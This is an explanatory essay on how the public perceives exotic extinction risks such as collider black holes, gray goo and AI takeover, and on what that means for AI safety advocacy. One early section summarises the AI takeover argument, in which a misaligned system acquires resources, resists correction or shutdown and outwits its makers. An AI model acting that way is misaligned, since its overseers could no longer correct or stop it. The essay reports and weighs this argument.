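# Public perception of exotic extinction risks and its effect on AI safety advocacy

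## What is an exotic extinction risk, and who warns about them?

An exotic extinction risk is a proposed way for humanity to end that has no precedent and that people know mainly through theory or argument. For example, physicists have discussed whether a particle collider could make a black hole that swallows the Earth, and computer scientists argue over whether a machine more intelligent than people would take control from humanity. Members of the public cannot check such a warning against memory, so they have to judge the argument or the person making it. How they do this matters a good deal to AI safety advocates, whose central warning is of this kind. These advocates are the people and organisations that try to persuade the public, companies or governments to reduce catastrophic risk from AI.

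The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), an early account of the wider category, defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. This includes futures where people survive but never recover. Most of the argument about AI concerns extinction itself, and Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, propose using "existential risk" mainly in that narrower sense.

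"Exotic" narrows the category further, to risks whose mechanism is unfamiliar. Nuclear war and pandemics could conceivably kill everyone, and Bostrom lists both, but they are familiar dangers. Atomic bombs destroyed two Japanese cities in 1945, and influenza and Covid-19 each killed millions of people, so people can imagine the worst case by scaling up something that has happened. Bostrom argues that human attitudes to risk grew out of long trial and error with recurring hazards, such as dangerous animals, poisonous food, epidemics and wars. People can't learn about extinction this way, because nobody would survive it.

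Five examples often come up in public debate. A high-energy collider might create a tiny black hole that sinks to the centre of the Earth and consumes the planet. Self-replicating nanomachines, robots the size of bacteria that feed on organic matter, might multiply until they had eaten the biosphere, an outcome nicknamed "gray goo". Genetically modified organisms might spread through wild populations and wreck the ecosystems that people depend on for food. An asteroid several kilometres across might strike the Earth and wipe out humanity, as an earlier impact probably wiped out the dinosaurs. An AI system more capable than people might escape their control and kill or permanently disempower them in pursuit of its own goals.

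The asteroid fits the definition least well. No one has witnessed such an impact, but there is geological evidence of several, and Bostrom cites an estimate that a body at least a kilometre wide hits the Earth about once every half a million years. There are no past AI takeovers from which to estimate a frequency. A black hole created by a particle collider is at the opposite extreme. Bostrom thought it seemed impossible under the best physical theories of the day, but he kept it on the list because physicists run experiments to find out what they do not know. He counts an outcome as a risk if people cannot rule it out with the knowledge they have. Some of the builders of the first atomic bomb worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but it was reasonable to raise the worry and check it, given what the builders knew at the time.

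### The argument about AI

As Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct it, the argument that AI could cause human extinction starts from the difficulty people have in specifying exactly what they want. Because of this, a very capable system may end up pursuing a goal its makers did not intend. It would probably also try to stay switched on, gather resources, become more capable and keep its goal unchanged, since these make almost any goal easier to reach. If it could also improve its own design, each improvement might make the next one easier, and it could pass human ability in a short time. When its makers noticed the mistake and tried to correct the system or shut it down, it would have a reason to resist, and it would probably win if it were far better than them at planning and persuasion. Critics reject the argument mainly because it relies on a series of speculations about a machine nobody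 has built. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute whom Swoboda and colleagues quote, called the claim "very unlikely and speculative" and did not believe that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to the picture of AI as something like a separate species. They see AI as a "normal" technology comparable to electricity, with large effects but no need for a special category of fear (summarised in Berkman Klein Center, 2025). A group of forecasters replied in AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. They dispute, among other things, the pair's doubts that superintelligence is coherent or achievable and their proposal to give "speculative" risks a low priority. The dispute over priority applies to exotic risks in general. *International AI Safety Report 2026 (2026)*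 says governments face an "evidence dilemma" over such risks, because early rules may turn out useless or harmful, while waiting for better evidence may leave society exposed.

An AI extinction scenario can be partly familiar. Swoboda and colleagues distinguish takeover from accidents and misuse, where the chief fear is that AI helps someone design and release a lethal pathogen. The result would be a pandemic, which everybody can picture. Someone told that AI could kill everyone may imagine either scenario, and researchers cannot tell which from a survey question that mentions only "AI" and "extinction".

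### Who the advocates are and what they want

Some critics hold that people would have many chances to stop a dangerous machine before it could harm them. The psychologist Steven Pinker's remedy for a doomsday computer is "don't build one". Swoboda and colleagues doubt that people could stop a superintelligence once it exists, since it could outwit anyone trying to unplug it, but they point out that advocates of a pause agree with Pinker that people have chances to prevent one from being built. Much of AI safety advocacy is an attempt to get governments to take one of those chances.

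The most modest request comes from inside the industry. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI laboratories, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, but did not ask any company to slow down yet (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Individual employees have used much stronger language. According to *Trump dismisses AI extinction fears as lab staff urge a slowdown* (Constantin, 2026), the researcher Jacob Coxon accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" when he left Anthropic in September 2026, and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, then put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent.

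The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, does research, trains researchers and campaigns. It is best known for the one-sentence warning in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The signatories asked the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but they didn't propose a particular law.

ControlAI, which works mostly with legislators, is more specific. Its staff had briefed 279 lawmakers by March 2026, according to *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026). More than 100 British parliamentarians support its *Campaign Statement*, which calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. ControlAI also drafted a bill to ban developing superintelligence in the United Kingdom, with criminal penalties, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it in 2026. Bills of that type very rarely become law, according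 to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*.

Two groups want a treaty to restrict AI training. PauseAI (2024), a campaigning movement open to the public, proposed a worldwide halt to training general systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, unless their developers can guarantee safety. An international agency like the one for atomic energy would approve new training runs. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that regards catastrophe as the most likely result of building superintelligence with present methods, has drafted a treaty. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes an agreement led by the United States and China that would forbid any training run above 10^24 computing operations, less than a tenth of what GPT-4 took. Owners would have to move any cluster of more than about 16 top-end AI chips, worth around $500,000,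 into monitored facilities. As a last resort, the draft allows military action against a site where someone is building superintelligence. MIRI cites an estimate that developers had already trained about 30 models above PauseAI's limit of 10^25 operations by 2025, so both proposals would now require developers to return to smaller training runs as well as stop scaling up.

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank founded in 2014, called in October 2025 for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is both broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and "strong public buy-in". *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) gives the full text of the statement. Its signatories include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and the political strategist Steve Bannon, as Bloomberg reported in *Prince Harry,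 Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). Because public support is one of the conditions for lifting the ban, it matters which public opinion is meant.

### Five separate opinions

People who cite polls on AI often conflate five things: believing a danger is possible, rating it likely, worrying about it, ranking it as a priority, and supporting a policy against it.

| Question | What the answer measures | Ruth's answer |
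|---|---|---|
| Could AI ever cause human extinction? | Belief that it is possible | Yes |
| Is it likely to happen this century? | Likelihood | No, perhaps one chance in a hundred |
| Do you worry about it? | Worry | No |
| Is it one of the issues that will decide your vote? | Priority | No |
| Should governments ban superintelligent AI until scientists agree it is safe? | Policy support | Yes |

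Ruth's views are consistent. She cannot rule out extinction from AI but thinks it remote, and she worries instead about her rent and her mother's health. She still supports a ban, because she sees no way it would hurt her and thinks a one in a hundred chance of everybody dying is reason enough. Both an advocate who counts her as a supporter of the ban and a sceptic who counts her as a voter who does not care about AI would be telling the truth. Her neighbour might lie awake over AI and think extinction quite likely, but oppose a ban because he expects other countries to ignore it. Researchers use the term salience for how high an issue ranks among the things a person cares about or votes on. Politicians who want to be re-elected have more reason to notice salience than agreement.

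The advocates' publicity draws on different rows of the table. The Center for AI Safety's press release cited a poll in which 61 percent of Americans believed that AI threatens humanity's future, which measures what people believe rather than how they vote. The Future of Life Institute's poll, in which 64 percent wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, measured policy support. Only 5 percent in the same poll favoured the present course of unregulated development, and the institute's president, Max Tegmark, claimed from this that 95 percent of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. That does not follow, because the 95 percent would include anyone who was undecided, and a person can want regulation and still want their country to build superintelligence first.

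The form of a question also matters. A prompted question names the danger, as all five of Ruth's did. An unprompted question, such as "What is the most important problem facing the country today?", leaves the respondent to name it. Ruth would say the cost of living, and AI would not cross her mind. Her prompted answers show how she reacts to the idea once somebody raises it, while her unprompted answer shows what was already on her mind. With exotic risks there is good reason to expect a wide gap between the two, since some respondents will first hear of the idea in the question.

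Some of those respondents will give a non-attitude, an answer made up on the spot by someone with no settled view. They answer because it seems polite, not to deceive. Signs of non-attitudes include the same people answering differently a few months later for no apparent reason, a small change of wording moving the totals, and many respondents switching to "don't know" when offered that option. Ruth's answer of one chance in a hundred may well be a non-attitude, since she had never before estimated how likely the world was to end.

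### Why compare a collider, a food and a computer program?

The Large Hadron Collider (the particle accelerator near Geneva), genetically modified soybeans and chatbots have little in common as engineering, but all three were new technologies that most people could not inspect. In each case, somebody warned of irreversible harm and scientists responded in public. The cases differ in whether people encounter the product in daily life, who profits from it and what the experts concluded. Comparing them can suggest whether the strangeness of a danger matters more or less than these other factors, though three cases are far too few to isolate a cause.

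Genetically modified food fits the category of exotic extinction risks least well. Some opponents have warned of ecological ruin, but most of the fear concerns health, the environment, unnaturalness or the power of seed companies, and hardly anyone avoids modified food to prevent human extinction. Opposition to it is good evidence of how fear of a new technology lasts, but weaker evidence of how people respond to the idea that everyone might die.

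Physicists rejected the collider fears, and scientific bodies broadly agree that the modified foods on sale are as safe to eat as conventional ones. There is no such agreement on AI. Expert views on the likelihood of losing control of it vary widely, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey from May and June 2026 in which the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2 percent if progress is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid. That threshold is lower than extinction, but the estimates still indicate a serious risk. Public indifference to the collider fears was in line with the physics, but the same indifference to AI may be a mistake. Some of the people who now say that AI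 could kill everyone are also building it, whereas the physicists who built the collider defended it.

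## Do dread and unfamiliarity explain what people fear?

Since the 1970s, psychologists have tried to explain why some dangers frighten people more than others that kill far more of them. Most of this work belongs to the psychometric paradigm, in which people rate many hazards on many scales and researchers look for the dimensions behind the ratings. They usually report two, dread and unfamiliarity. Dread combines catastrophic potential, lack of control, involuntariness and gut fear. Unfamiliarity, often called "unknown risk", covers hazards that seem new, unobservable, delayed or poorly understood by science. An AI takeover appears to be an extreme case of both, which suggests that people should find it terrifying. The evidence on dread fits that prediction fairly well, but unfamiliarity does not reliably make people more afraid.

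### From ratings to dimensions

In a 1978 study that became a model for later research, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon, a civic group, and their husbands about 30 activities and technologies, from swimming and food colouring to handguns and nuclear power. Some participants judged the risk of dying from each item, and others judged its benefit to society. The least risky item got a score of 10, and one that seemed twice as risky got 20. Everyone then rated all 30 items from 1 to 7 on nine scales, such as whether people take the risk voluntarily and whether it kills them one at a time or in large numbers. Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the study with 75 Americans in 2013, using the same list and almost the same wording (*What makes risk acceptable?*, 2016).

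The researchers average the answers to give each hazard one score on each scale. Many of the scales are correlated. For example, the hazards that people rate as newest tend to be ones whose risks they think nobody fully knows. Factor analysis, a statistical technique, uses these correlations to replace the nine scales with a smaller number of weighted sums. It finds the sum that captures the most variation between hazards, then finds a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures the most of the remaining variation. A scale's "loading" is its correlation with one of these sums. Researchers name each sum by looking at which scales have high loadings and deciding what it seems to measure.

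The table gives the loadings from 2013, with the average scores of two of the hazards.

| Scale, from 1 to 7 | Loading on unfamiliarity | Loading on dread | Nuclear power | Food preservatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary to involuntary | 0.64 | 0.65 | 5.08 | 3.99 |
| Immediate to delayed | 0.83 | −0.18 | 4.39 | 5.51 |
| Known to unknown, for the people exposed | 0.98 | 0.03 | 3.59 | 4.73 |
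| Known to unknown, for science | 0.85 | −0.10 | 2.47 | 3.19 |
| Uncontrollable to controllable | −0.34 | −0.88 | 2.19 | 4.00 |
| New to old | −0.88 | −0.31 | 3.73 | 4.34 |
| Kills one at a time to kills many at once | −0.18 | 0.85 | 5.97 | 2.86 |
| Common to dreaded | −0.20 | 0.90 | 5.28 | 2.44 |
| Certain not to be fatal to certain to be fatal | −0.70 | 0.67 | 5.71 | 3.04 |

A minus sign often reflects only the direction of the scale. Old hazards score high for age, so the −0.88 in that row means that newer hazards are less familiar. Unfamiliarity accounted for 47 percent of the variation between hazards and dread for 37 percent. In 1978 the figures were 59 and 21 percent, and involuntariness and lack of control were associated mainly with unfamiliarity instead of dread. The make-up of the dimensions therefore varies somewhat with the sample and the year, though Fox-Glassman and Weber still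 found recognisable versions of both 35 years later. Neither study had enough participants to test the differences statistically.

Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987) extended the map to 81 hazards and 18 scales. The higher a hazard scored on dread, the riskier people judged it to be and the more they wanted governments to regulate it strictly. Unfamiliarity was less closely related to both.

### Why nuclear power frightened the public more than the experts

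Slovic, Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein compared three lay groups with professional risk assessors in *Rating the Risks* (1979). Members of the League of Women Voters and students ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 hazards, while members of a local community club ranked it eighth and the experts ranked it 20th. The experts ranked surgery, swimming and X-rays as riskier than the lay groups did.

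The groups seem to have meant different things by "risk". Experts' ratings followed the estimated number of deaths per year so closely that the three psychologists concluded the experts were judging only annual deaths. Lay ratings followed the death counts only loosely. Ratings of dread and lethality, together with people's own guesses about deaths in a normal year and a disastrous one, predicted the League members' and students' judgments almost perfectly. Nuclear power stood out for the number of deaths people expected in a disastrous year. Almost 40 percent of respondents expected more than 10,000, and more than a quarter expected at least 100,000. An official study of reactor safety had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, with odds of about two million to one against it in a given year.

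Annual deaths are a poor measure of an exotic extinction risk because there are no past victims to count. An expert can instead multiply the number of possible deaths by their probability. A 1% chance of losing all eight billion people over the next hundred years averages 800,000 deaths a year, about two-thirds of the number now killed on the world's roads. But that figure depends entirely on the 1% estimate. The nine psychometric scales include how likely a mishap is to be fatal if it happens, but not how likely it is to happen.

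### Familiar dangers can seem worse

In the 2013 ratings, people tended to see unfamiliar hazards as less risky, which contradicts the idea that people fear what they do not know. The safest item got a perceived-risk score of 10, and handguns, the riskiest, averaged 77. On this scale, each extra unit of dread was associated with a score about 4.4 points higher, and each extra unit of unfamiliarity with a score about 4.5 points lower. Handguns, smoking and fire fighting all ranked near the top, and how they kill is widely known. Food colouring ranked near the bottom, although respondents thought that the people who eat it know little about its risks.

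Unfamiliarity may predict fear badly because it combines newness, which seems to raise perceived risk, with ignorance, which seems to lower it. When Fox-Glassman and Weber held the other scales constant, perceived risk rose by 14 points for each point by which a hazard was rated newer, and by 17 points for each point by which the people exposed were rated as knowing the danger better. These estimates are shaky because they come from fitting nine overlapping scales to only 30 hazards, and the same calculation gave the odd result that controllable hazards seem riskier.

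In *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024) tested the theory on a much longer list. Their Basel Risk Norms cover 1,004 sources of risk, including vaccination, nuclear energy and artificial intelligence. One sample of 1,506 people judged how risky the items were, and another of 2,360 rated them on the nine scales. Two dimensions again captured almost 80 percent of the variation, but one of them accounted for most of that. It resembled dread and had a correlation of 0.82 with perceived risk. The second dimension captured barely more than the ones below it and did not match unfamiliarity very well. A risk's newness, and ignorance of it among the people exposed, correlated at least as strongly with the dread-like dimension as with the second. Unfamiliarity may have looked like a separate dimension in the earlier work partly because the list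 of hazards was so short.

### Where AI might fall on the map

Hussain and colleagues do not report AI's scores separately. They finished collecting data on 10 October 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so those scores would show how people saw AI before chatbots became popular. Only the first row of the following map comes from measurement. The other rows illustrate how the theory would treat each case.

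| Hazard | Dread | Unfamiliarity | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Highest of 30 hazards | 10th of 30 | Ratings from 2013 |
| Genetically modified food | Moderate | High | Illustration |
| Black hole from a particle collider | Extreme on paper | Extreme | Illustration |
| AI chatbot | Low | Moderate and falling | Illustration |
| AI takeover | Extreme on paper | High | Illustration |

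The position of modified food is estimated from the measured scores of food preservatives, which people find unfamiliar but not very frightening. Modified food is newer and has attracted more alarm, so it probably ranks higher on both unfamiliarity and dread. Even so, few people expect it to kill many people at once, and dread alone would not predict how strongly people oppose it.

A black hole or an AI takeover would get the top score on four parts of dread: killing many people at once, certain death, involuntariness and lack of control. The remaining part, gut fear, does not automatically follow. A person can agree that a black hole would kill everyone and still think calmly about the collider because they don't believe it will make one. This hardly mattered for the original list of hazards, since everyone accepts that cars crash and guns go off. With exotic extinction risks, people disagree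 mainly about whether the event could happen at all, and rating how terrible it would be cannot settle that.

AI has two rows because the term covers two hazards that seem very different to the people rating them. A single average score for "artificial intelligence" would combine ratings of an assistant that helps someone write a letter with ratings of a machine that takes control from humanity.

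### Sjöberg's objections

The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg argued for years that the psychometric paradigm explains much less than it appears to, mainly because researchers average the ratings. Averaging removes the disagreements between people, so the dimensions only have to explain the differences between hazards. *Factors in Risk Perception* (Sjöberg, 2000) reports that the model explains only around 20 percent of the variance in the unaveraged ratings.

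High and low figures for how much the scales explain can both be right. Suppose that a quarter of all the variation in people's risk ratings comes from differences between hazards, and three quarters comes from people disagreeing about the same hazard. If the scales explain 80 percent of the differences between hazards and none of the differences between people, they will explain 80 percent of the variation in an analysis of averages and 20 percent in an analysis of individual answers. In practice, people disagree a good deal. The participants in 2013 scored 0.37 for perceived risk on a measure of agreement that runs from 0 for none to 1 for identical rankings.

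Sjöberg also thought the standard scales had left something out. In studying fears of nuclear waste and of a disaster like Chernobyl, he asked people whether the technology tampered with nature. *Perceived risk and tampering with nature* (2000) reports that their answers predicted perceived risk much better than the classic dimensions, which lost most or all of their predictive power once he included tampering in the same equation. Dread of nuclear power may therefore owe a lot to a sense that people should not meddle with such forces. In *Perceived information technology risks and attitudes* (2002), he proposed the same factor as a missing element in attitudes to technology generally. It applies easily to modified food, where many objections are moral. Whether people see software as tampering with nature is less clear, though building a mind to rival the human one might strike some of them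 that way.

Sjöberg was harsher in his later *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication*, where he argued that novelty has little effect on perceived risk, that researchers had measured dread badly, and that trust in the science matters far more than trust in the people managing a hazard. If he was right about trust, an AI company that seems honest and caring will not reassure anyone who doubts that its researchers understand their systems. He also held that experts perceive risk much as the public does, except that they judge the risks they are responsible for managing to be drastically smaller.

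Defenders of the paradigm can reply that averages are the right data for explaining why a society fears nuclear power more than X-rays, even though explaining why one neighbour fears nuclear power and another doesn't takes individual answers. Fox-Glassman and Weber concede that averages lose detail and probably make people look more consistent than they are, but they see value in a broad view across many technologies. The Basel data also give the defenders some support. Hussain and colleagues used the nine scales to predict the average riskiness of hazards held back from the model, and explained 82 percent of the variation. When they added data on the words people associate with each hazard, the figure rose to 91 percent. The original scales had missed some of the emotional tone of a hazard and how common the word for it is.

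The defence of averages does not address the remaining point, tampering with nature. Its predictive power is impressive, but the direction of cause is uncertain, because a person may agree that nuclear power tampers with nature because they already oppose it. The same doubt applies to dread. Reporting a gut fear of something is already close to calling it risky, so a strong correlation between the two explains little.

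The psychometric paradigm may help explain why AI takeover might worry the public more than faulty bank software. It is much less useful for predicting which members of the public will worry, and this matters to AI safety advocates because a campaign has to persuade particular people.

### How benefits change the fear

Many people appear to judge a technology's risks partly by how they feel about it overall, a shortcut psychologists call the affect heuristic. Someone who likes a technology tends to rate its benefits as high and its risks as low, and someone who dislikes it does the reverse. Useful technologies aren't necessarily safe, however, and dangerous ones, such as cars, often survive because they are useful. In experiments that Melissa Finucane and colleagues published in 2000, people who read about a technology's benefits tended to lower their estimate of its risks, although they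 had learned nothing new about the risks. This is better evidence for the heuristic than a correlation between perceived risks and benefits, which could arise because people know real facts about both.

The shortcut affects each person's own judgments, but it may not appear when those judgments are averaged across people. Fox-Glassman and Weber found no relationship between average judged risk and average judged benefit across 30 technologies. Surgery, for example, was judged fairly risky and very beneficial, while food colouring was judged neither.

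Two German surveys from 2024 show how this trade-off works for AI. *Misalignments in AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) compared 1,100 members of the German public with 119 academic AI experts, most of them also in Germany. Each participant saw 15 of 71 short statements about what AI might do in the next ten years, such as creating many jobs or regarding humans as a threat. They rated how likely each development was, how risky for them personally, how useful, and whether it was good or bad overall. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −100 to +100.

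| Average rating | Public | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 12.7 | 25.2 |
| Risk | 34.7 | 19.3 |
| Benefit | −5.2 | 15.3 |
| Overall value | −19.7 | −4.0 |

The public gave benefit about twice as much weight as risk when judging whether a development was good or bad, and the experts gave it about three times as much. People who saw more risk tended to see less benefit, and this correlation was stronger among the public (−0.64) than among the experts (−0.30). The difference is consistent with experts knowing enough to consider risk and benefit separately while other people rely more on a general feeling. However, the expert sample was small. The researchers recruited its 119 members through their own networks and published email addresses, and 11 of them claimed only basic knowledge of AI.

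*Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by the same team, analysed the public's answers by statement instead of by person. Risk and benefit together explained 96.4 percent of the differences in overall value between the 71 statements. When the team compared people, using each person's average across the statements they saw, the figure was 82 percent. Sjöberg would have expected such a drop, though both analyses use averages. Part of the fit may also come from the format, since people gave all these ratings one after another and may have tried to be consistent.

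The most interesting result for exotic extinction risks is that how likely people thought a development was had no significant relation to how good or bad they thought it, after accounting for risk and benefit. People can evidently consider a future terrible without thinking it likely, or expect one without minding it. The public did, however, rate the statements that AI will destroy humanity and that humans will lose control of it as more likely than the experts did.

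Brauner and colleagues call their work psychometric and borrow Slovic's rating-scale method. They did not ask about dread, newness or scientific knowledge, so their results can't be used to place AI on Slovic's classic map of risks. The results do suggest that an advocate who describes only a technology's danger leaves out the consideration that most people weigh more heavily.

### How a small accident becomes a large fear

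In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. It released so little radiation that probably nobody will die of it, yet the accident ruined the finances of the plant's owner and led to stricter rules and stronger opposition around the world. Slovic argued in *Perception of risk* that such reactions occur because people treat an accident as a signal. They learn little from a train crash that kills many passengers, because they already understand trains, but they take a minor accident in a poorly understood system as a sign that worse may follow. Unfamiliarity may matter more in reactions to accidents than in ratings of fear, because it affects how much people learn from an event.

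Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988), in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, tried to describe what happens after an event signals danger. News of the danger passes through what they call amplification stations, which include scientists, journalists, campaigners, public agencies and friends. Each selects and interprets some of the information, then passes on a version that may be more or less alarming than the one it received. People who hear the news may then stop buying a product, protest or demand new laws, and these reactions do damage of their own, sometimes to industries that had nothing to do with the original event.

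The process can also make a danger seem smaller. Indoor radon and driving without a seat belt kill many people, but in the 1980s the public took relatively little interest in either. Kasperson and colleagues call this attenuation. They did not claim to have a theory that could predict which risks would be amplified or attenuated. This is a serious limit, because their account fits whether or not a fear spreads.

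The framework still helps show how exotic extinction risks differ from nuclear power. No accident has signalled these risks, so people learn of them only from what researchers, campaigners and company executives say. Brauner and colleagues report that Neri and Cozman argued in 2019 that experts can amplify public perception of existential threats from AI through their public statements, without any actual disaster. Much then depends on who is speaking. Kasperson and colleagues expected audiences to believe an independent scientist more readily than a press release from the nuclear industry, which they assumed would play down its dangers. AI developers who warn of extinction are neither independent scientists nor an industry playing down its dangers.

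A real accident involving AI, even a small one, could change this. McDaniels (1988), in *Chernobyl's Effects on the Perceived Risks of Nuclear Power*, surveyed a small group just before the Chernobyl disaster and ran another survey just after it. Dread of nuclear power had risen, and so had the sense that people understood its risks. Perceived severity had fallen, which is a surprising result after the worst reactor accident in history and a reason to be cautious about so small a sample. Still, the rise in both dread and perceived understanding fits the 2013 ratings, in which the most frightening hazards were both dreaded and well known.

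### What the dimensions predict for AI

If people come to see an AI takeover as a real possibility, their dread of it is likely to make them judge it very risky and want strict regulation. Its unfamiliarity probably adds little to their fear and may even reduce it, because people find it hard to fear a process they cannot picture. Advocates could therefore make a takeover more frightening by explaining step by step how it might happen, even though this would also make it less mysterious.

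Chatbots complicate the prediction because they have made one kind of AI ordinary, and familiarity doesn't have a fixed effect on dread. Nuclear power is the nearest precedent. In 1978 it was an outlier on both dread and unfamiliarity. By 2013, after decades of use, it had fallen to 10th of the 30 hazards on unfamiliarity, but it was still the most dreaded, and people ranked it second only to handguns in risk. Commercial flying became both less dreaded and less unfamiliar over the same period, as accidents and deaths declined. Vaccinations became more dreaded and more unfamiliar despite long use and an improving safety record, a change that Fox-Glassman and Weber connect with loud public voices questioning them.

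Findings on AI itself are mixed. Brauner and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Krieger and colleagues (2024), which found that familiarity and trust are associated with lower perceived risk from AI designed for specific tasks. They also cite Lee and colleagues (2024), who found that people who knew more about ChatGPT tended to see greater risks in AI. The two findings may concern different things, since someone can be comfortable using a tool without knowing how it works or what its makers say about it.

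Daily chatbot use may plausibly reduce unfamiliarity without changing dread of a takeover, but nobody has shown this with these data. The Basel ratings predate ChatGPT, and the German surveys, which came after it, did not include the dread and unfamiliarity scales. The outcome probably depends on whether people see the chatbots they use and the AI they are warned about as the same kind of thing. Someone who uses a chatbot every day and hears that its successors may kill everyone has more reason to connect the two than most holiday passengers in 1980 had to connect their airliner with a nuclear bomber. If people do connect them, the affect heuristic suggests that a helpful assistant will make the warning harder to believe, though a few visible failures could quickly have the opposite effect.

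## How did the public respond to fears about the Large Hadron Collider?

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) is a ring-shaped machine, 27 kilometres around, in which physicists smash protons together at almost the speed of light. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, built it under the border between France and Switzerland and switched it on in September 2008. Newspapers and broadcasters in several countries reported fears that it would destroy the Earth. Most people seem to have stayed calm, although few dangers could sound more dreadful or less familiar. The minority who worried never formed a lasting movement.

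### The Brookhaven scare

Physicists had assessed the risk of a similar disaster twenty years before the public heard of one. Kapusta (2008), in *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks*, recalls that in the 1970s some theorists thought an accelerator at Berkeley, California, might create super-dense matter that would grow until it consumed the planet. A committee met for a day and a half in January 1978, agreed that this would not happen, and gave its reasons in a one-page paper that few physicists saw. Two physicists mentioned the closed-door meetings in a magazine article in 1993. The FBI then put both on a watch list in case they became targets of the Unabomber, who was mailing bombs to scientists.

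The public scare began in March 1999, when *Scientific American* described the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a new machine at Brookhaven National Laboratory that would recreate conditions from just after the Big Bang. A reader named Walter Wagner wrote to ask whether it might also create a miniature black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied in print that it would not. He raised another possibility, strangelets, but said a disaster from those was "not plausible" either. According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), his comments set off a surge of media inquiries. In July *The Sunday Times* ran the story under the headline "Big Bang machine could destroy Earth".

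Besides a black hole that would swallow the planet, people feared two other outcomes. One was that the collider would produce a strangelet, a hypothetical clump of matter containing "strange" quarks as well as the two kinds found in ordinary nuclei, which might convert every nucleus it touched into more strange matter. The other was that empty space might be unstable, and a violent enough collision could tip it into a lower energy state. A bubble of this new vacuum would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

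Brookhaven's director asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to review all three. They reported in September 1999 that RHIC was safe. Public concern then died down, according to *ALICE and the Apocalypse* (Larsen, 2017), a study of particle accelerators in science fiction and public debate. The collider started up in 2000.

### The start-up at CERN

The LHC revived the worry because it would reach much higher energies. In 2001 two physicists calculated that if space has extra dimensions, the LHC might produce many black holes. A reporter then asked one of the physicists what would happen if the black holes did not evaporate. CERN published safety studies in 2003 and June 2008.

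By then Wagner and a colleague, Luis Sancho, had sued in Hawaii to stop the machine. Physics World's *CERN hopes LHC report will dispel doomsday fears* (2008) calls Wagner a trained nuclear physicist, while Larsen describes him as a lawyer with a biology degree and a minor in physics. The federal court dismissed the suit in 2008 for lack of jurisdiction. Johnson (2009), in *The Black Hole Case*, notes that similar obstacles had kept every suit against the LHC from reaching a ruling on the merits, and that CERN has legal immunity in both its host countries.

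The British press and broadcasters covered the start-up heavily. Johnston (2008) reported in *LHC fever hits the UK* that BBC Radio 4 gave a whole day of programmes to it, and that a former head of CERN went on the station's morning news programme to assure listeners that no black hole would destroy the world. One headline read "Are we all going to die next Wednesday?" The physicist Brian Cox said that Wilczek received death threats. James Gillies, CERN's head of public relations, heard from many people who feared for their lives, and some told him he was evil and was going to destroy the world. TechRadar reported this under the title *Scientists get death threats from idiots over possible apocalypse*.

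On 10 September 2008 the engineers sent protons round the ring but did not collide them. Nine days later an electrical fault caused a helium leak and damaged several magnets, and the LHC stayed out of service until November 2009.

### How many people were worried?

UMR Research, a New Zealand polling company, asked 750 adults about the collider in September 2008. It found that 53 percent had followed the story moderately to very closely. It also reported that 27 percent were moderately to very concerned that the machine would create a black hole and end the world. Curia's *Hadron Collider* (2008), a short summary on another polling firm's website, gives no base for the 27 percent, so a reader would take it as a share of the whole sample, but the New Zealand Herald and the Science Media Centre's *Kiwis surveyed on the Large Hadron Collider* both give it as a share of those who had followed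 the story.

The Herald's version is almost certainly right. Twenty-seven percent of 53 percent is about 14 percent of all adults, which fits the paper's opening line that "more than 10 per cent" of New Zealanders were concerned. If the 27 percent had covered everyone, the paper could have reported that more than a quarter of the country feared the end of the world. New Zealand's Science Media Centre also gives 10 percent as the share of everyone surveyed, probably by rounding down the Herald's phrase. The 14 percent excludes people who had ignored the news but would have worried if told about the danger.

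Curia adds that 8 percent were very concerned, which is about 4 percent of adults if that figure has the same base. The sampling looks sound, since the sample size and margin of error match those of the company's regular, nationally representative telephone survey, which UMR Research's *privacy survey 2008* (2008) describes.

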